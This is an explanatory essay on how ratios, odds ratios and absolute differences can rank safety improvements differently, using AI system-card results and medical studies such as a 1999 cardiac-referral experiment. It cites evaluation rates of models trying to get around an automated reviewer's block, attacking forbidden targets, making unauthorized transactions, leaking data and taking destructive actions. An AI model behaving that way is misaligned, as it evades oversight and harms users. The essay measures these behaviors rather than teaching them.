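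When failures are rare, the five measures give only two kinds of information. The failure-rate ratio, the odds ratio and the log-odds difference all show the share of failures removed, while the success-rate ratio and the absolute difference show how many cases changed. For example, when failures fall from 2% to 1%, the success rate rises by 1.02% of its old value, which is close to the absolute difference of 1 percentage point.

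Real data can follow the pattern in the table quite closely. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drugs for high blood pressure. Without treatment, the risk of a stroke within five years was about 20% in one group of patients and 1.5% in another. The drugs multiplied that risk by 0.6 in both groups. The survival ratio (medicine's name for the success-rate ratio) was 1.10 in the high-risk group and 1.01 in the low-risk group, and the absolute differences were 8 points and 0.6 points. The odds ratios were closer together, at 0.55 and 0.60. A doctor who saw only the survival ratios might think that the drugs barely work in low-risk patients, even though they prevent 40% of strokes in both groups.

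### Which of Astra's gains was larger?

The measures conflict on two results from the Astra system card, one from OpenAI's own prompt-injection test and one from its test of whether a model tries to get around a barrier.

| Measure | Prompt injection (3.77% to 0.21%) | Getting around a barrier (64% to 19%) | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-rate ratio | 0.056 | 0.30 | Prompt injection |
| Odds ratio | 0.054 | 0.13 | Prompt injection |
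| Log-odds difference | −2.92 | −2.03 | Prompt injection |
| Success-rate ratio | 1.037 | 2.25 | Barrier |
| Absolute difference | 3.56 points | 45 points | Barrier |

Prompt injection has the larger gain on three of the five measures, but that count doesn't settle which gain is larger. The odds ratio and the log-odds difference always give the same ranking, because the second is the logarithm of the first. The success-rate ratio also could not be large for prompt injection, since its cap was 1.039 and Astra reached 1.037.

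Which improvement is larger depends on what the comparison is for. For someone who wants to know how much harder the model has become to attack, it is the prompt-injection result, where failures fell by a factor of 18. For someone who wants to know in how many runs the new model would behave differently, it is the barrier result, where the new model avoids 450 failures per 1,000 runs, compared with 36 for prompt injection. I can't see a sense of "larger" that would settle the question for both readers.

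The same split appears in *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026), which describes training a small model, GPT-5-Mini, to put a developer's instructions above those of users and outside text. When human attackers adapted their attacks to the model, its robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which cut the attackers' success rate by 67%. When the model had a written safety policy to follow, its rate of unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, a reduction of 89%. The relative reduction in failures is larger on the policy test, but the absolute difference (24.4 points against 5.9) and the success-rate ratio (1.38 against 1.06) are larger on the attack test.

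Near the ceiling, measures based on failures also become sensitive to rounding and to the choice of older model. In OpenAI's test of direct attacks, where the user openly tries to override the developer's instructions, TechRepublic puts Sol's failure rate at about 0.05%. The Astra card puts Astra's robustness at 99.99%, a failure rate of 0.01%. The rounded figures give a fivefold reduction, but the unrounded reduction could be anywhere from threefold to elevenfold. The success-rate ratio is about 1.0004 across that range. On indirect attacks, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better than Sol, with a failure rate of 2.94%, so the reduction to Astra is 14-fold from Luna, compared with 18-fold from Sol.

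The failure-rate ratio and the odds ratio can also rank two improvements in opposite orders if one starts from a high failure rate. Suppose the failure rate falls from 50% to 25% on one test and from 2% to 0.8% on another. That is a drop of 50% on the first test and 60% on the second, but the odds of failure fall by 67% on the first and 60% on the second.

This happens in the Astra card too. Failures fell by 82% on the simulated workplace tasks without a confirmation policy and by 70% on the barrier test. The odds of failure fell by 85% and 87%, respectively. The gap between the odds ratios is small, but the barrier test shows the larger improvement by odds and the smaller one by failures.

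### Counting successes instead of failures

A lab can usually describe the same test as a count of failures or of successes. Switching between them turns the odds ratio into its reciprocal but only changes the sign of the absolute difference, since a 45-point fall in failures is a 45-point rise in successes.

The two rate ratios have no such link. A failure-rate ratio of 0.50 corresponds to a success-rate ratio of 1.50 when failures fall from 50% to 25%, but to one of 1.001 when they fall from 0.2% to 0.1%. Shannin and Brumback (2021) give an example in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* where switching from one ratio to the other reverses a conclusion. An exposure raises the risk of an outcome from 70% to 90% in men and from 20% to 30% in women. The risk grew by a factor of 1.29 in men and 1.50 in women, so the exposure seems to affect women more. But the chance of avoiding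 the outcome fell by two thirds in men (from 30% to 10%) and by only an eighth in women (from 80% to 70%), so by this measure the exposure seems to affect men more. The odds ratio and the absolute difference show a larger effect in men whichever outcome we count.

Colnet and colleagues write that people usually see this lack of symmetry as a drawback of the two rate ratios. The physician Mindel Sheps raised this problem in 1958, when she asked whether to count the living or the dead.

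Although neither rate ratio determines the other, the two together determine both failure rates. If *F* is the failure-rate ratio and *S* is the success-rate ratio, then:

*p*₀ = (*S* − 1) / (*S* − *F*)

For the barrier test, this gives 1.25 / 1.95, or 64%. Multiplying by *F* gives the new rate, 19%. A lab that published both ratios with enough digits would therefore reveal the rates, so it would gain nothing by withholding them.

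Counting successes is also useful when nearly every case is a failure, because the success-rate ratio is then sensitive to changes that barely move the failure-rate ratio. On OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology, GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 11.5% of attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%, and Astra refused 97.3%. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the refusal rate halved, but the failure rate rose only from 88.5% to 94.2%, a relative increase of 6%. The odds of failure doubled, as we'd expect, because the odds ratio is close to the reciprocal of the success-rate ratio when successes are rare.

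The dip at Sol also affects what OpenAI could claim for Astra. Astra refused these attacks 17 times as often as Sol, but only 8.5 times as often as GPT-5.5. Its failure rate was 97% lower than either model's. So a measure that is stable when the old model nearly always fails can be unstable when the old model rarely fails, and vice versa.

### When all the measures must agree

The measures often agree on which of two improvements is larger, and Shannin and Brumback proved that in some cases they must. Suppose comparisons A and B each have an old and a new failure rate, with all four rates strictly between 0% and 100%. If the failure-rate ratio and the success-rate ratio both show a larger gain in A, then the absolute difference and the odds ratio do too.

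The theorem covers two more measures, which Shannin and Brumback call cumulative hazard ratios. One is the ratio of the logarithms of the success rates, which stays constant as the number of independent attacks grows. The other is the same ratio for the failure rates.

The odds ratio equals the failure-rate ratio divided by the success-rate ratio. So if A has the smaller failure-rate ratio and the larger success-rate ratio, it also has the smaller odds ratio, and hence the larger gain.

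For the absolute difference, we can write the same quantity in two ways:

*p*₀ − *p*₁ = *p*₀ × (1 − *F*) = (1 − *p*₀) × (*S* − 1)

A has the larger absolute difference whether or not its old failure rate was lower than B's. If A's old failure rate was at least as high as B's, A's absolute difference, *p*₀ × (1 − *F*), is larger because A also removed a larger share of its failures. If A's old failure rate was lower, its old success rate was higher. Its success rate also grew by a larger proportion, so its absolute difference, which also equals (1 − *p*₀) × (*S* − 1), is again larger.

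This argument assumes that both comparisons are improvements. If one model improved on its test and the other got worse, every measure ranks them in the same order.

Shannin and Brumback also calculated that the two rate ratios disagree one time in six if all four rates are random numbers between 0% and 100%. Disagreement is possible only when both comparisons move in the same direction, which happens half the time with random rates, so the ratios disagree in one third of those cases. Model releases mostly fall into this group, since labs expect improvements on most of their tests.

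Real failure rates aren't random, and a new model usually resembles the old one. When Shannin and Brumback made the new rates tend to be close to the old ones, disagreement fell from 16.7% of all cases to 6.7%. Neither figure is an estimate for AI tests, whose baselines range from under 1% to over 90% in the Astra card alone.

For two improvements, the same algebra gives a quick check:

1. Find the test with the higher old failure rate. If it also has the larger relative reduction, it has the larger gain by every measure, and there is nothing more to compute.
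2. If it has the smaller relative reduction, compute both success-rate ratios. If the other test has the larger one, that test has the larger gain by every measure.
3. If the two rate ratios still point in opposite directions, a claim that one gain is larger has to name the measure.

The first step works because removing a larger share of a larger failure rate always gives a larger absolute difference. This test also had a lower success rate to begin with, so dividing the difference by that rate gives a larger proportional rise in successes.

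We can try the check on the separate kinds of harm in OpenAI's workplace tests, again without the confirmation policy.

| Outcome | Failure rate, Sol to Astra | Relative reduction | Success-rate ratio | Absolute difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% to 6.8% | 82% | 1.50 | 31.2 points | 0.119 |
| Leaks of private data | 14.1% to 4.3% | 70% | 1.11 | 9.8 points | 0.274 |
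| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% to 1.7% | 87% | 1.13 | 11.2 points | 0.117 |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% to 0.0% | 100% | 1.03 | 2.9 points | 0 |

Unauthorized transactions had a higher old failure rate than data leaks and a larger relative reduction, so the first step is enough to show that they improved more. We need the second step to compare data leaks with messages to outsiders, because leaks had the higher old rate but the smaller relative reduction. Messages also had the larger success-rate ratio, so they improved more by every measure.

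Whether transactions or messages improved more depends on the measure. Messages had the larger relative reduction, but transactions had the larger success-rate ratio and nearly three times the absolute difference. The odds ratios are so close that rounding in the published rates could reverse their order.

Destructive actions have the largest possible relative reduction but the smallest absolute difference in the table. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, because their new rate is zero. Depending on the measure, a press release could present either destructive actions or transactions as the greatest improvement.

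### Several releases in a row

Failure-rate ratios multiply across releases if every model is evaluated on the same test. If *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates of three successive models, then *p*₁/*p*₀ × *p*₂/*p*₁ = *p*₂/*p*₀, because the middle rate cancels. Success-rate ratios and odds ratios also multiply. Absolute differences and log-odds differences add.

OpenAI's August card for GPT-5.6 lets readers track five successive versions of ChatGPT on a single test of whether they give disallowed help with nonviolent illegal behavior.

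| Version | Failure rate | Change in failures | Points gained | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 6.6% | | | |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 4.3% | −35% | 2.3 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.6% | −63% | 2.7 | −1.02 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 1.3% | −19% | 0.3 | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.3% | −77% | 1.0 | −1.48 |
| First version to last | 6.6% to 0.3% | −95% | 6.3 | −3.16 |

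The relative reductions add up to 194%, which is meaningless. To combine them, we have to turn each one back into a ratio and multiply the ratios. This gives 0.65 × 0.37 × 0.81 × 0.23 ≈ 0.045, so failures fell by about 95% overall. Similarly, two reductions of 50% combine to give a reduction of 75%.

Which release helped most also depends on the measure. The August release helped most by the failure-rate ratio and the log-odds difference, while the May update helped most by percentage points. OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference between the June and August versions on this test, so chance may account for much of the most impressive percentage in the table.

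Percentages can also mislead when a model gets worse and then recovers. In the same card, the failure rate on prompts about extremism was 5.7% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 7.5% for GPT-5.5 Instant, then returned to 5.7% with the May update. The failure rate rose by 32% and then fell by 24%, although both changes were 1.8 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, the changes are +0.29 and −0.29. An announcement of the May update could truthfully have claimed 24% fewer failures than the previous version, even though the model was no better on this test than GPT-5.3 Instant.

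Ratios can be chained across releases only if the test stays the same. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and data change over time. For example, one of its tests looks at what a model does after an automated reviewer has blocked a command. OpenAI first reported that Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, then reported 7.3% after slightly updating the test. If we multiplied a ratio from the old version by one from the new version, Sol's rate would not cancel, and the product would not compare any two models on the same test.

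The barrier test changed in the same update. Astra's failure rate in a later run was 17.4% instead of 19%. Dividing 17.4% by Sol's 64% would be a mistake because Sol's figure comes from the original version of the test.

### Normalized gain and log reduction

Other fields have long used versions of the failure-rate ratio. Vaccine efficacy, for example, is the relative reduction in cases, so a vaccine with 90% efficacy has a failure-rate ratio of 0.10.

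Physics teachers use one to compare courses. In 1998 the physicist Richard Hake, in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, examined test results from 6,542 students in 62 introductory courses. Students took a test of basic mechanics before and after the course. Some classes knew more than others at the start, so Hake divided the rise in the average score by the largest rise that was possible:

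normalized gain = (score after − score before) / (100% − score before)

When the score is the percentage of correct answers, the normalized gain is the absolute difference divided by the old failure rate, so it equals the relative reduction in wrong answers. According to the University at Buffalo's *Evidence of Active Learning's Effectiveness*, Hake found an average gain of 0.23 in traditional courses and 0.48 in courses where students took an active part. In a model announcement, these gains would appear as 23% and 48% fewer errors.

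Teachers have also had to decide how to average these gains, as labs must if they summarize many tests in one number. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) describes two methods. One calculates a single gain from the class's average scores, as Hake did, and the other calculates each student's gain and then averages them.

Averaging students' gains can give a very different result from calculating the gain in their average score. Suppose one student goes from 20% to 60%, a gain of 0.5, and another slips from 90% to 80%, a gain of −1. The average of their gains is −0.25, which suggests that the course did harm. But their average score rose from 55% to 70%, a gain of 0.33. The second student has more effect on the average gain because they started with few errors, so losing 10 points doubled their error rate.

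The two Astra results show a milder version of the same effect. The average of their relative reductions, 94% and 70%, is 82%. If we average the failure rates first, the reduction is 72%, because nearly all the failures occur in the barrier test. A lab that reported "82% fewer failures across our safety tests" would therefore need to explain how it averaged the results.

Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) concluded that normalized gain is biased in favor of groups with high starting scores. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, they used data on 4,551 students in 89 courses at 17 institutions to compare it with Cohen's d, which divides the rise in scores by the spread of students' scores.

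A rise of 10 points is a normalized gain of 0.2 for a class that started at 50%, but 0.5 for one that started at 80%. If the last errors are harder to remove than the first, the class that started at 80% deserves the extra credit. If not, the measure is biased toward classes that start ahead. The same question applies to models near the ceiling, and it can't be answered by calculating the gain.

Microbiologists face an even wider range of rates when they test disinfectants, so they use a logarithm. A log reduction is the number of times that a treatment divides the surviving microbes by ten. A 1-log reduction leaves 10% of them alive, and a 3-log reduction leaves 0.1%. In our terms:

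log reduction = −log₁₀(failure-rate ratio)

By this measure, Astra achieved a 1.25-log reduction in successful prompt injections and a 0.53-log reduction in attempts to get around a barrier. The five versions of ChatGPT achieved 1.34 logs between them. The scale has no ceiling, and going from 99% to 99.9% safe counts as much as going from 90% to 99%.

Log reductions can also be added, so water engineers sum those of successive treatment stages. An AI developer could do the same for layers of protection. If a model complies with 10% of attacks and a separate filter misses 10% of those, 1% get through, for a total reduction of 2 logs. But the filter's miss rate has to be measured on attacks that got past the model, because a filter that misses 10% of ordinary attacks may miss far more of these.

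### The case against the failure-rate ratio

The most common complaint about the failure-rate ratio is that it doesn't show how many failures a change prevents. The ratio is 0.50 when failures fall from 20% to 10%, and also when they fall from 2 in a million to 1 in a million. In a million uses, the first change prevents 100,000 failures and the second prevents one. If the failures were equally harmful, the ratio wouldn't help a lab choose between the two changes.

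The same objection applies to the odds ratio, which is 0.44 for the first change and 0.50 for the second. It also applies to the log-odds difference, which has no ceiling but doesn't show how many people are affected. One defense of all three is that they measure how far a model has changed, and that how much the change matters is a separate question. That defense is reasonable as long as the lab doesn't use the ratio to answer both questions.

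The failure-rate ratio is undefined when the old model never failed. On OpenAI's test of hateful content, the May update of GPT-5.5 Instant had a success rate of 1.000, and the June update had 0.965. The failure rate rose from zero to 3.5%, so the ratio would require dividing by zero. The August release of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.982. Its failure rate was 49% lower than the June update's, but its relative change from the May update is undefined. The absolute difference is easy to state in both cases, with Sol 1.7 percentage points better than the June update and 1.8 points worse than the May update.

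When the new model has no failures, the ratio is defined, but it is zero however high the old rate was. Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs on OpenAI's hardest hacking tasks and took destructive actions in 2.9% of the workplace tests. Astra did neither in these tests. Both are reductions of 100%, but neither proves that the true rate is zero. How high the true rate could still be depends on the number of runs.

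With the confirmation policy in place, none of the four models in the workplace tests took any destructive actions. For each pair of models, the failure-rate ratio and the odds ratio are then both zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The success-rate ratio is 1 and the absolute difference is 0, so those two measures still show that the test found no change.

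## How misread ratios caused disputes in medicine

Medical researchers often use odds ratios to compare high success rates, and readers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates. Newspapers made this mistake in 1999 when they reported on a study of how American physicians respond to chest pain.

### The chest-pain study

By the late 1990s, several studies had found that black patients and women with heart disease were less likely than white patients and men to undergo certain procedures. It was unclear how much of this difference came from physicians' decisions and how much from insurance, symptoms or patients' wishes. *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment that isolated the effect of physicians' decisions.

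Researchers filmed eight actors describing chest pain, one for each combination of race (black or white), sex and age (55 or 70). The actors wore identical gowns, read the same scripts and made the same hand movements. At two national meetings, 720 primary-care physicians each watched one interview, saw the patient's test results and decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube to the heart to look for blocked arteries. The physicians knew the study was about clinical decisions, but not that it was about race and sex.

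The physicians referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women. They also happened to refer 90.6% of the white patients and 84.7% of the black patients. Schulman and colleagues put these rates in a table, but in the abstract they gave only odds ratios, which were 0.60 both for women compared with men and for black patients compared with white patients.

*Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) reports that one newspaper wrongly told its readers that black people and women were "40% less likely" to get a referral. A trade newsletter made the same mistake. Its article *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999) said that women received 60% of the referrals that men did, and black women 40%. If that were true, physicians would have referred only about 54% of the women and 36% of the black women. California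 Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, which summarized a report in the Philadelphia Inquirer, gave the actual referral rates of 91% and 85% and noted that black women accounted for most of the difference.

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published a correction in the same journal later that year. They pointed out that the ratio of the referral rates was 0.93, so women and black patients were about 7% less likely to be referred, not 40%.

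The gap also came almost entirely from black women. When Schulman and colleagues compared each group with white men, the odds ratio was 1.0 for black men, 1.0 for white women and 0.4 for black women. Black women made up half of the women and half of the black patients, so their lower referral rate reduced the average for both. With 180 physicians in each group, the published averages are consistent with 142 referrals for black women and 163 for each of the other groups.

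| Measure | Women and men | Black women and white men |
|---|---|---|
| Referral rates | 84.7% and 90.6% | 78.9% and 90.6% |
| Ratio of referral rates | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Ratio of non-referral rates | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Absolute difference | 5.9 points | 11.7 points |
| Odds ratio for referral | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The evidence that the effect was confined to black women is only suggestive. The test for it gave a *p*-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and only two actors played the black women.

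The correction was right about the newspapers' arithmetic, but "7% less likely" makes the gap look smaller than it was. Physicians did not refer 15.3% of the women and 9.4% of the men, so women were about 1.6 times as likely to go without a referral. Black women were more than twice as likely as white men to go without one. Schulman told reporters that all of the patients should have been referred based on their symptoms. If so, each missing referral was a failure, and 1.6 is the ratio of the failure rates.

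Physicians referred 84.7% of the women, and the men's rate could not exceed 100%, so the ratio of the women's referral rate to the men's could not have been lower than 0.85. The newspaper's 40% would have been nearly correct for the rate of not being referred, which was 39% lower for men than for women.

### Why researchers use odds ratios

Although the study had simple percentages to report, it used an odds ratio, partly because of logistic regression, the standard method for studying how several factors affect a yes-or-no outcome. Logistic regression adds up the factors' effects on the log-odds scale and then converts the total into a rate, which therefore always lies between 0% and 100%. Each factor's effect is a difference in log-odds, which converts directly into an odds ratio.

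Schulman and colleagues used logistic regression to compare patients with the same age, type of pain and test results. But they had randomly assigned physicians to cases in a design that already balanced these factors, so the odds ratio was about 0.6 with or without the adjustment. The plain referral rates would have made nearly as fair a comparison. Similarly, a lab that gives two models the same prompts seldom needs an odds ratio to compare them fairly.

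*The odds ratio*, a statistical note in the BMJ, gives three reasons why odds ratios appear so often in that journal. An odds ratio describes the relationship between two yes-or-no variables, with a margin of error. Odds ratios are also used in logistic regression and in case-control studies, where researchers recruit people who have a disease and people who don't, then look for differences in their pasts.

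A case-control study can't measure failure rates, because the researchers decide how many sick people to include. Suppose a disease affects 2% of 10,000 smokers and 1% of 10,000 nonsmokers, and a researcher recruits all 300 patients along with 300 healthy people. About 149 of the healthy recruits will be smokers. Among the recruits, 200 of 349 smokers are ill (57%) and 100 of 251 nonsmokers are (40%). The ratio of these rates is 1.4, but it would change if the researcher recruited more healthy people. The odds ratio would not:

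(200 / 149) / (100 / 151) = 2.03

This is close to the true risk ratio of 2. Leaving out most of the healthy people raises the odds of illness by the same factor in smokers and nonsmokers, so the factor cancels in the odds ratio. Cummings (2009), in *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios*, traces this insight to a 1951 paper by Jerome Cornfield and notes that it made case-control studies far more useful. The odds ratio would also be the right measure for engineers who collected 300 failed conversations and 300 good ones to find out whether long conversations cause failures.

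### The argument in the journals

The case for odds ratios is weaker in trials, where researchers can measure the rates directly. In *Down with odds ratios!*, Sackett, Deeks and Altman (1996) explained that their journal, *Evidence-Based Medicine*, instead reported relative risk reductions and the number of patients a doctor would need to treat to prevent one bad outcome. They thought clinicians would understand these measures more easily. Cummings finds that argument weak on its own, because if odds ratios were otherwise better, medical schools could teach clinicians to read them.

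Davies, Crombie and Tavakoli defended odds ratios in the BMJ in 1998. They accepted that reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio overstates the effect, but argued that this seldom leads to a serious qualitative error. A treatment that looks helpful will still be helpful, and an effect that looks large will usually be large.

Deeks (1998), in *When can odds ratios mislead?*, replied that this was correct for treatments that raise a rate but short-sighted for the more common treatments that lower one. Doctors usually see those results as percentage reductions, which magnify the discrepancy between odds and risk. For example, in seven trials of antimicrobial drugs for pregnant women whose waters had broken early, the drugs reduced the odds of delivery within seven days by 49% but the risk by only 19%. The corresponding ratios, 0.51 and 0.81, might both pass for a moderate benefit, even though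 the first reduction is more than twice the second.

Deeks also cited a trial of a program to help women breastfeed for longer. By three months, 32 of 51 women in the program had stopped (63%), compared with 52 of 57 women outside it (91%). The program reduced the risk of stopping by 31% and the odds of stopping by 84%. Deeks used this to show how far an odds ratio can exaggerate, and a reader told of an "84% reduction" would expect fewer than 63% of the women to have stopped. But although the 31% reduction is accurate, readers would get little idea from it that the share of women still breastfeeding was about four times as high in the program (37%) as outside it (9%).

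Deeks and Davies agreed that the odds ratio and the risk ratio always point in the same direction. The chest-pain study, published a few months later, suggests that agreement on direction is not enough. The newspapers had the direction right, but a reader would surely judge a fall in referrals from 91% to 54% more harshly than a fall from 91% to 85%.

The statistician Stephen Senn took the opposite view from critics of the odds ratio. In *Rare Distinction and Common Fallacy*, an online BMJ reply to another article by Altman, Deeks and Sackett, he called the odds ratio the "gold standard" and wrote that the risk ratio is acceptable only when events are rare, because it then approximates the odds ratio. The odds ratio is symmetric, so it avoids the choice between deaths and survivors that Sheps had raised in 1958. Senn compared using a risk ratio to testing for an association with only half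 the numbers in a two-by-two table.

Senn's argument works well for statisticians who want a single number that covers both outcomes. It helps less with communication, because the odds ratio doesn't show which outcome is rare. In the chest-pain study, readers who had only the odds ratio of 0.6 couldn't tell that it was nearly right as a ratio of missed-referral rates (men compared with women) but badly wrong as a ratio of referral rates (women compared with men).

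Cummings adds that symmetry matters little when failures are rare, because few people would then want the success-rate ratio. When both outcomes are common, a researcher can publish both rate ratios.

Supporters also argue that odds ratios are more likely than risk ratios to be the same for everyone, because a treatment can double any odds but can't double a success rate that is already above 50%. Altman, Deeks and Sackett replied that we can always swap the two groups so that the risk ratio is below 1, and any rate can be halved. Suhail Doi and colleagues reopened this argument in the 2020s. Cummings thinks a ratio can be useful without being the same for everyone, provided it describes an average.

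The odds ratio does poorly by that standard. Cummings used a hypothetical trial to show why. Half the patients have a 20% chance of some outcome without treatment, and the other half have an 80% chance. Treatment multiplies the odds by 4 in both halves.

| Patients | Untreated | Treated | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk half | 20% | 50% | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| High-risk half | 80% | 94.1% | 1.18 | 4.00 |
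| Everyone | 50% | 72.1% | 1.44 | 2.58 |

The risk ratio for everyone is 1.44, which lies between the ratios for the two halves and means that the average risk rose by 44%. The odds ratio for everyone is 2.58, even though it is 4 for every patient. The comparison is unbiased because the treated and untreated groups contain the same mix of patients. Statisticians say that the risk ratio is "collapsible" and the odds ratio is not. Similarly, if a lab's new model had a quarter of the old odds of failure on every prompt, the odds ratio for easy and hard prompts combined would show a smaller improvement.

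Cummings prefers risk ratios for this reason. That seems right for a randomized comparison where the researchers know both rates. The odds ratio is still necessary for case-control studies and convenient in regression.

### Converting an odds ratio into a risk ratio

If a paper gives an odds ratio and the baseline rate, readers can recover the risk ratio. Zhang and Yu (1998), in *What’s the Relative Risk?*, popularized a formula for this:

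risk ratio = odds ratio / [(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₀ × odds ratio]

Their example compares deaths among newborns with very low birth weight at two hospitals. The death rate was 18% at Hospital A and 24% at Hospital B. But after an adjustment for the babies' condition, Hospital A looked worse, with an odds ratio of 3.27. It would be natural to conclude that a baby at Hospital A had more than three times the risk of death. Using Hospital B's 24% as the baseline, the formula gives:

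3.27 / (0.76 + 0.24 × 3.27) = 2.12

So the risk was about twice as high. Zhang and Yu suggest making this correction when the outcome affects more than 10% of people and the odds ratio is above 2.5 or below 0.5.

The formula is exact for a simple odds ratio calculated from two rates. It can be wrong for an adjusted odds ratio, which is the kind Zhang and Yu wanted to convert. An adjusted odds ratio compares patients who are alike in other respects, but the baseline rate may vary widely between groups of such patients, and the formula accepts only one baseline.

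Another of Cummings's invented examples shows how large the error can be. In 10,000 low-speed car crashes and 1,000 high-speed ones, half of the people at each speed wear seat belts. Belts halve the risk of death, from 1% to 0.5% at low speed and from 50% to 25% at high speed. Overall, 5.5% of people without belts die and 2.7% of those with belts do, so the risk ratio is 0.50. But a logistic regression that adjusts for speed gives an odds ratio of 0.36. Converting this with the overall baseline risk of 5.5% gives a risk ratio of 0.37, so a reader would conclude that seat belts prevent 63% of deaths instead of 50%.

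The formula barely changes the odds ratio because deaths are rare overall, but 83% of the deaths occurred in high-speed crashes, where they were not rare. When failures are rare, the odds ratio for two overall rates approximates the ratio of those rates, but this approximation can fail for an adjusted odds ratio if most failures come from a small, dangerous subset. AI tests could easily have this pattern, with nearly all of a model's failures occurring on a few hostile prompts.

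Zhang and Yu's formula performed fairly well when they tested it on simulated data. In one case, the true risk ratio was 2.0, the adjusted odds ratio was 4.5, and the formula gave 2.3. They still recommended estimating the risk ratio directly where possible. Cummings lists several regression methods that do this, and warns that the conversion can also produce incorrect confidence intervals. When a reader has only a published odds ratio, *Converting an odds ratio to a range of plausible relative risks* proposes reporting a range instead of a single figure. For the seat belts, baseline risks from 1% to 50% would give risk ratios from 0.36 to 0.53, a range that at least includes the correct value.

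### How often papers get it wrong

Medical researchers, like journalists, sometimes misread odds ratios. For *An Odd Measure of Risk* (2001), Holcomb, Chaiworapongsa and colleagues searched a database for "odds ratio" and reviewed every matching article from 1998 and 1999 in two leading obstetrics and gynecology journals. Of the 151 articles they could use, 39 (26%) described an odds ratio as if it were a risk ratio, for example by calling an odds ratio of 3 "a threefold risk". Only one article in the two years explained why the two ratios would be close.

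The mistake doesn't always matter. Holcomb and colleagues used Zhang and Yu's formula to estimate the risk ratio in 30 of the 39 articles, and in half of these it differed from the odds ratio by more than 20%. Among all 107 articles where they could make the estimate, the difference was over 20% in 47 and over 50% in 18. These counts are approximate because many of the odds ratios were adjusted.

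One article in the survey reported that a woman's risk of difficult labor rose "more than 20-fold" if her twin sister had experienced it, based on an odds ratio of 24. But among women whose twin had not had a difficult labor, 11% had one themselves, and 20 times 11% is 220%. The estimated risk ratio was 6.75. Readers who know the baseline can check any claimed multiple this way, since a multiple that gives a result above 100% can't be a ratio of rates.

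Knol and colleagues found fewer outright errors in a later survey of more prominent journals. They examined 288 randomized trials published in 2008 in five general medical journals, including the BMJ and the Lancet. The main outcome was a yes-or-no event in 193 of the trials, and 24 of those reported an odds ratio for it. None of the 24 explicitly misinterpreted the odds ratio, but three used wording that could mislead readers, and none warned them against misreading it.

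The potential for confusion was still large. In one trial, doctors had to work out a dose of adrenaline from the label on the container. With one style of label, 11 of 14 doctors made an error, and with the other, 3 of 14 did. The published odds ratio was 13.4, but the risk ratio was 3.7. Another trial compared two ways of helping very premature babies breathe. In one subgroup, 89.0% of babies on the gentler treatment and 94.3% of those on a ventilator had died or still needed help with breathing at 28 days. The odds ratio of 0.49 suggests that the gentler treatment halved the risk, when it reduced it by only 6%. (The share of babies who were alive and breathing without help did nearly double, from 5.7% to 11.0%.)

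The misreading also appears in teaching materials. Voas and Watt (2024), in *The odds are it's wrong*, found it in the answers to exercises for a bestselling statistics textbook, where it had remained through several editions. In their example, 98% of women and 92% of men pass a course. The odds ratio is 4.26, but women are "obviously not four and a quarter times more likely" to pass. They are 6.5% more likely to pass and a quarter as likely to fail.

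### Gaps that widen and narrow at once

The relative gap in the chest-pain study was 7% if we count referrals and 60% if we count missed referrals, so avoiding odds ratios doesn't settle which figure to report. People who track health disparities (differences in health between social groups) face this choice every time health improves. James Scanlan, a lawyer who has written about the problem for decades, argues that as a bad outcome becomes rarer, the relative gap between two groups tends to widen for the bad outcome and narrow for the good one.

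To see why, suppose two groups take a test, and their scores follow bell curves of the same width with averages half a standard deviation apart. Everyone below a cutoff fails. Lowering the cutoff lets more people in both groups pass but doesn't change the difference between their average scores.

| Failure rate, higher-scoring group | Failure rate, lower-scoring group | Ratio of failure rates | Ratio of success rates | Absolute gap |
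|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.1% | 1.4 | 1.62 | 19.1 points |
| 20% | 36.6% | 1.8 | 1.26 | 16.6 points |
| 5% | 12.6% | 2.5 | 1.09 | 7.6 points |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 | 1.02 | 2.4 points |

The failure ratio is the lower-scoring group's failures divided by the higher-scoring group's, and the success ratio is the higher-scoring group's successes divided by the lower-scoring group's. Someone comparing failures would say that inequality has more than doubled, while someone comparing successes would say that it has almost vanished. The odds ratio also rises, from 2.2 to 3.5, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

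In health, we can think of the score as a person's resistance to a disease, and of better medicine as a lower cutoff for survival. Scanlan concludes that we can't tell from either ratio whether a disparity has really changed unless we account for how common the outcome is.

The pattern is only a tendency, though. If a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, as the blood-pressure drugs did for strokes, the ratio of the two groups' risks doesn't change. A rising ratio could come from a falling overall rate, worse care for one group, or both. Whatever its cause, the ratio matters because a health service that wants to prevent the remaining deaths needs to know how they are divided between the groups. If the two groups in the table are the same size, the lower-scoring group accounts for 58% of failures at the highest cutoff and 77% at the lowest.

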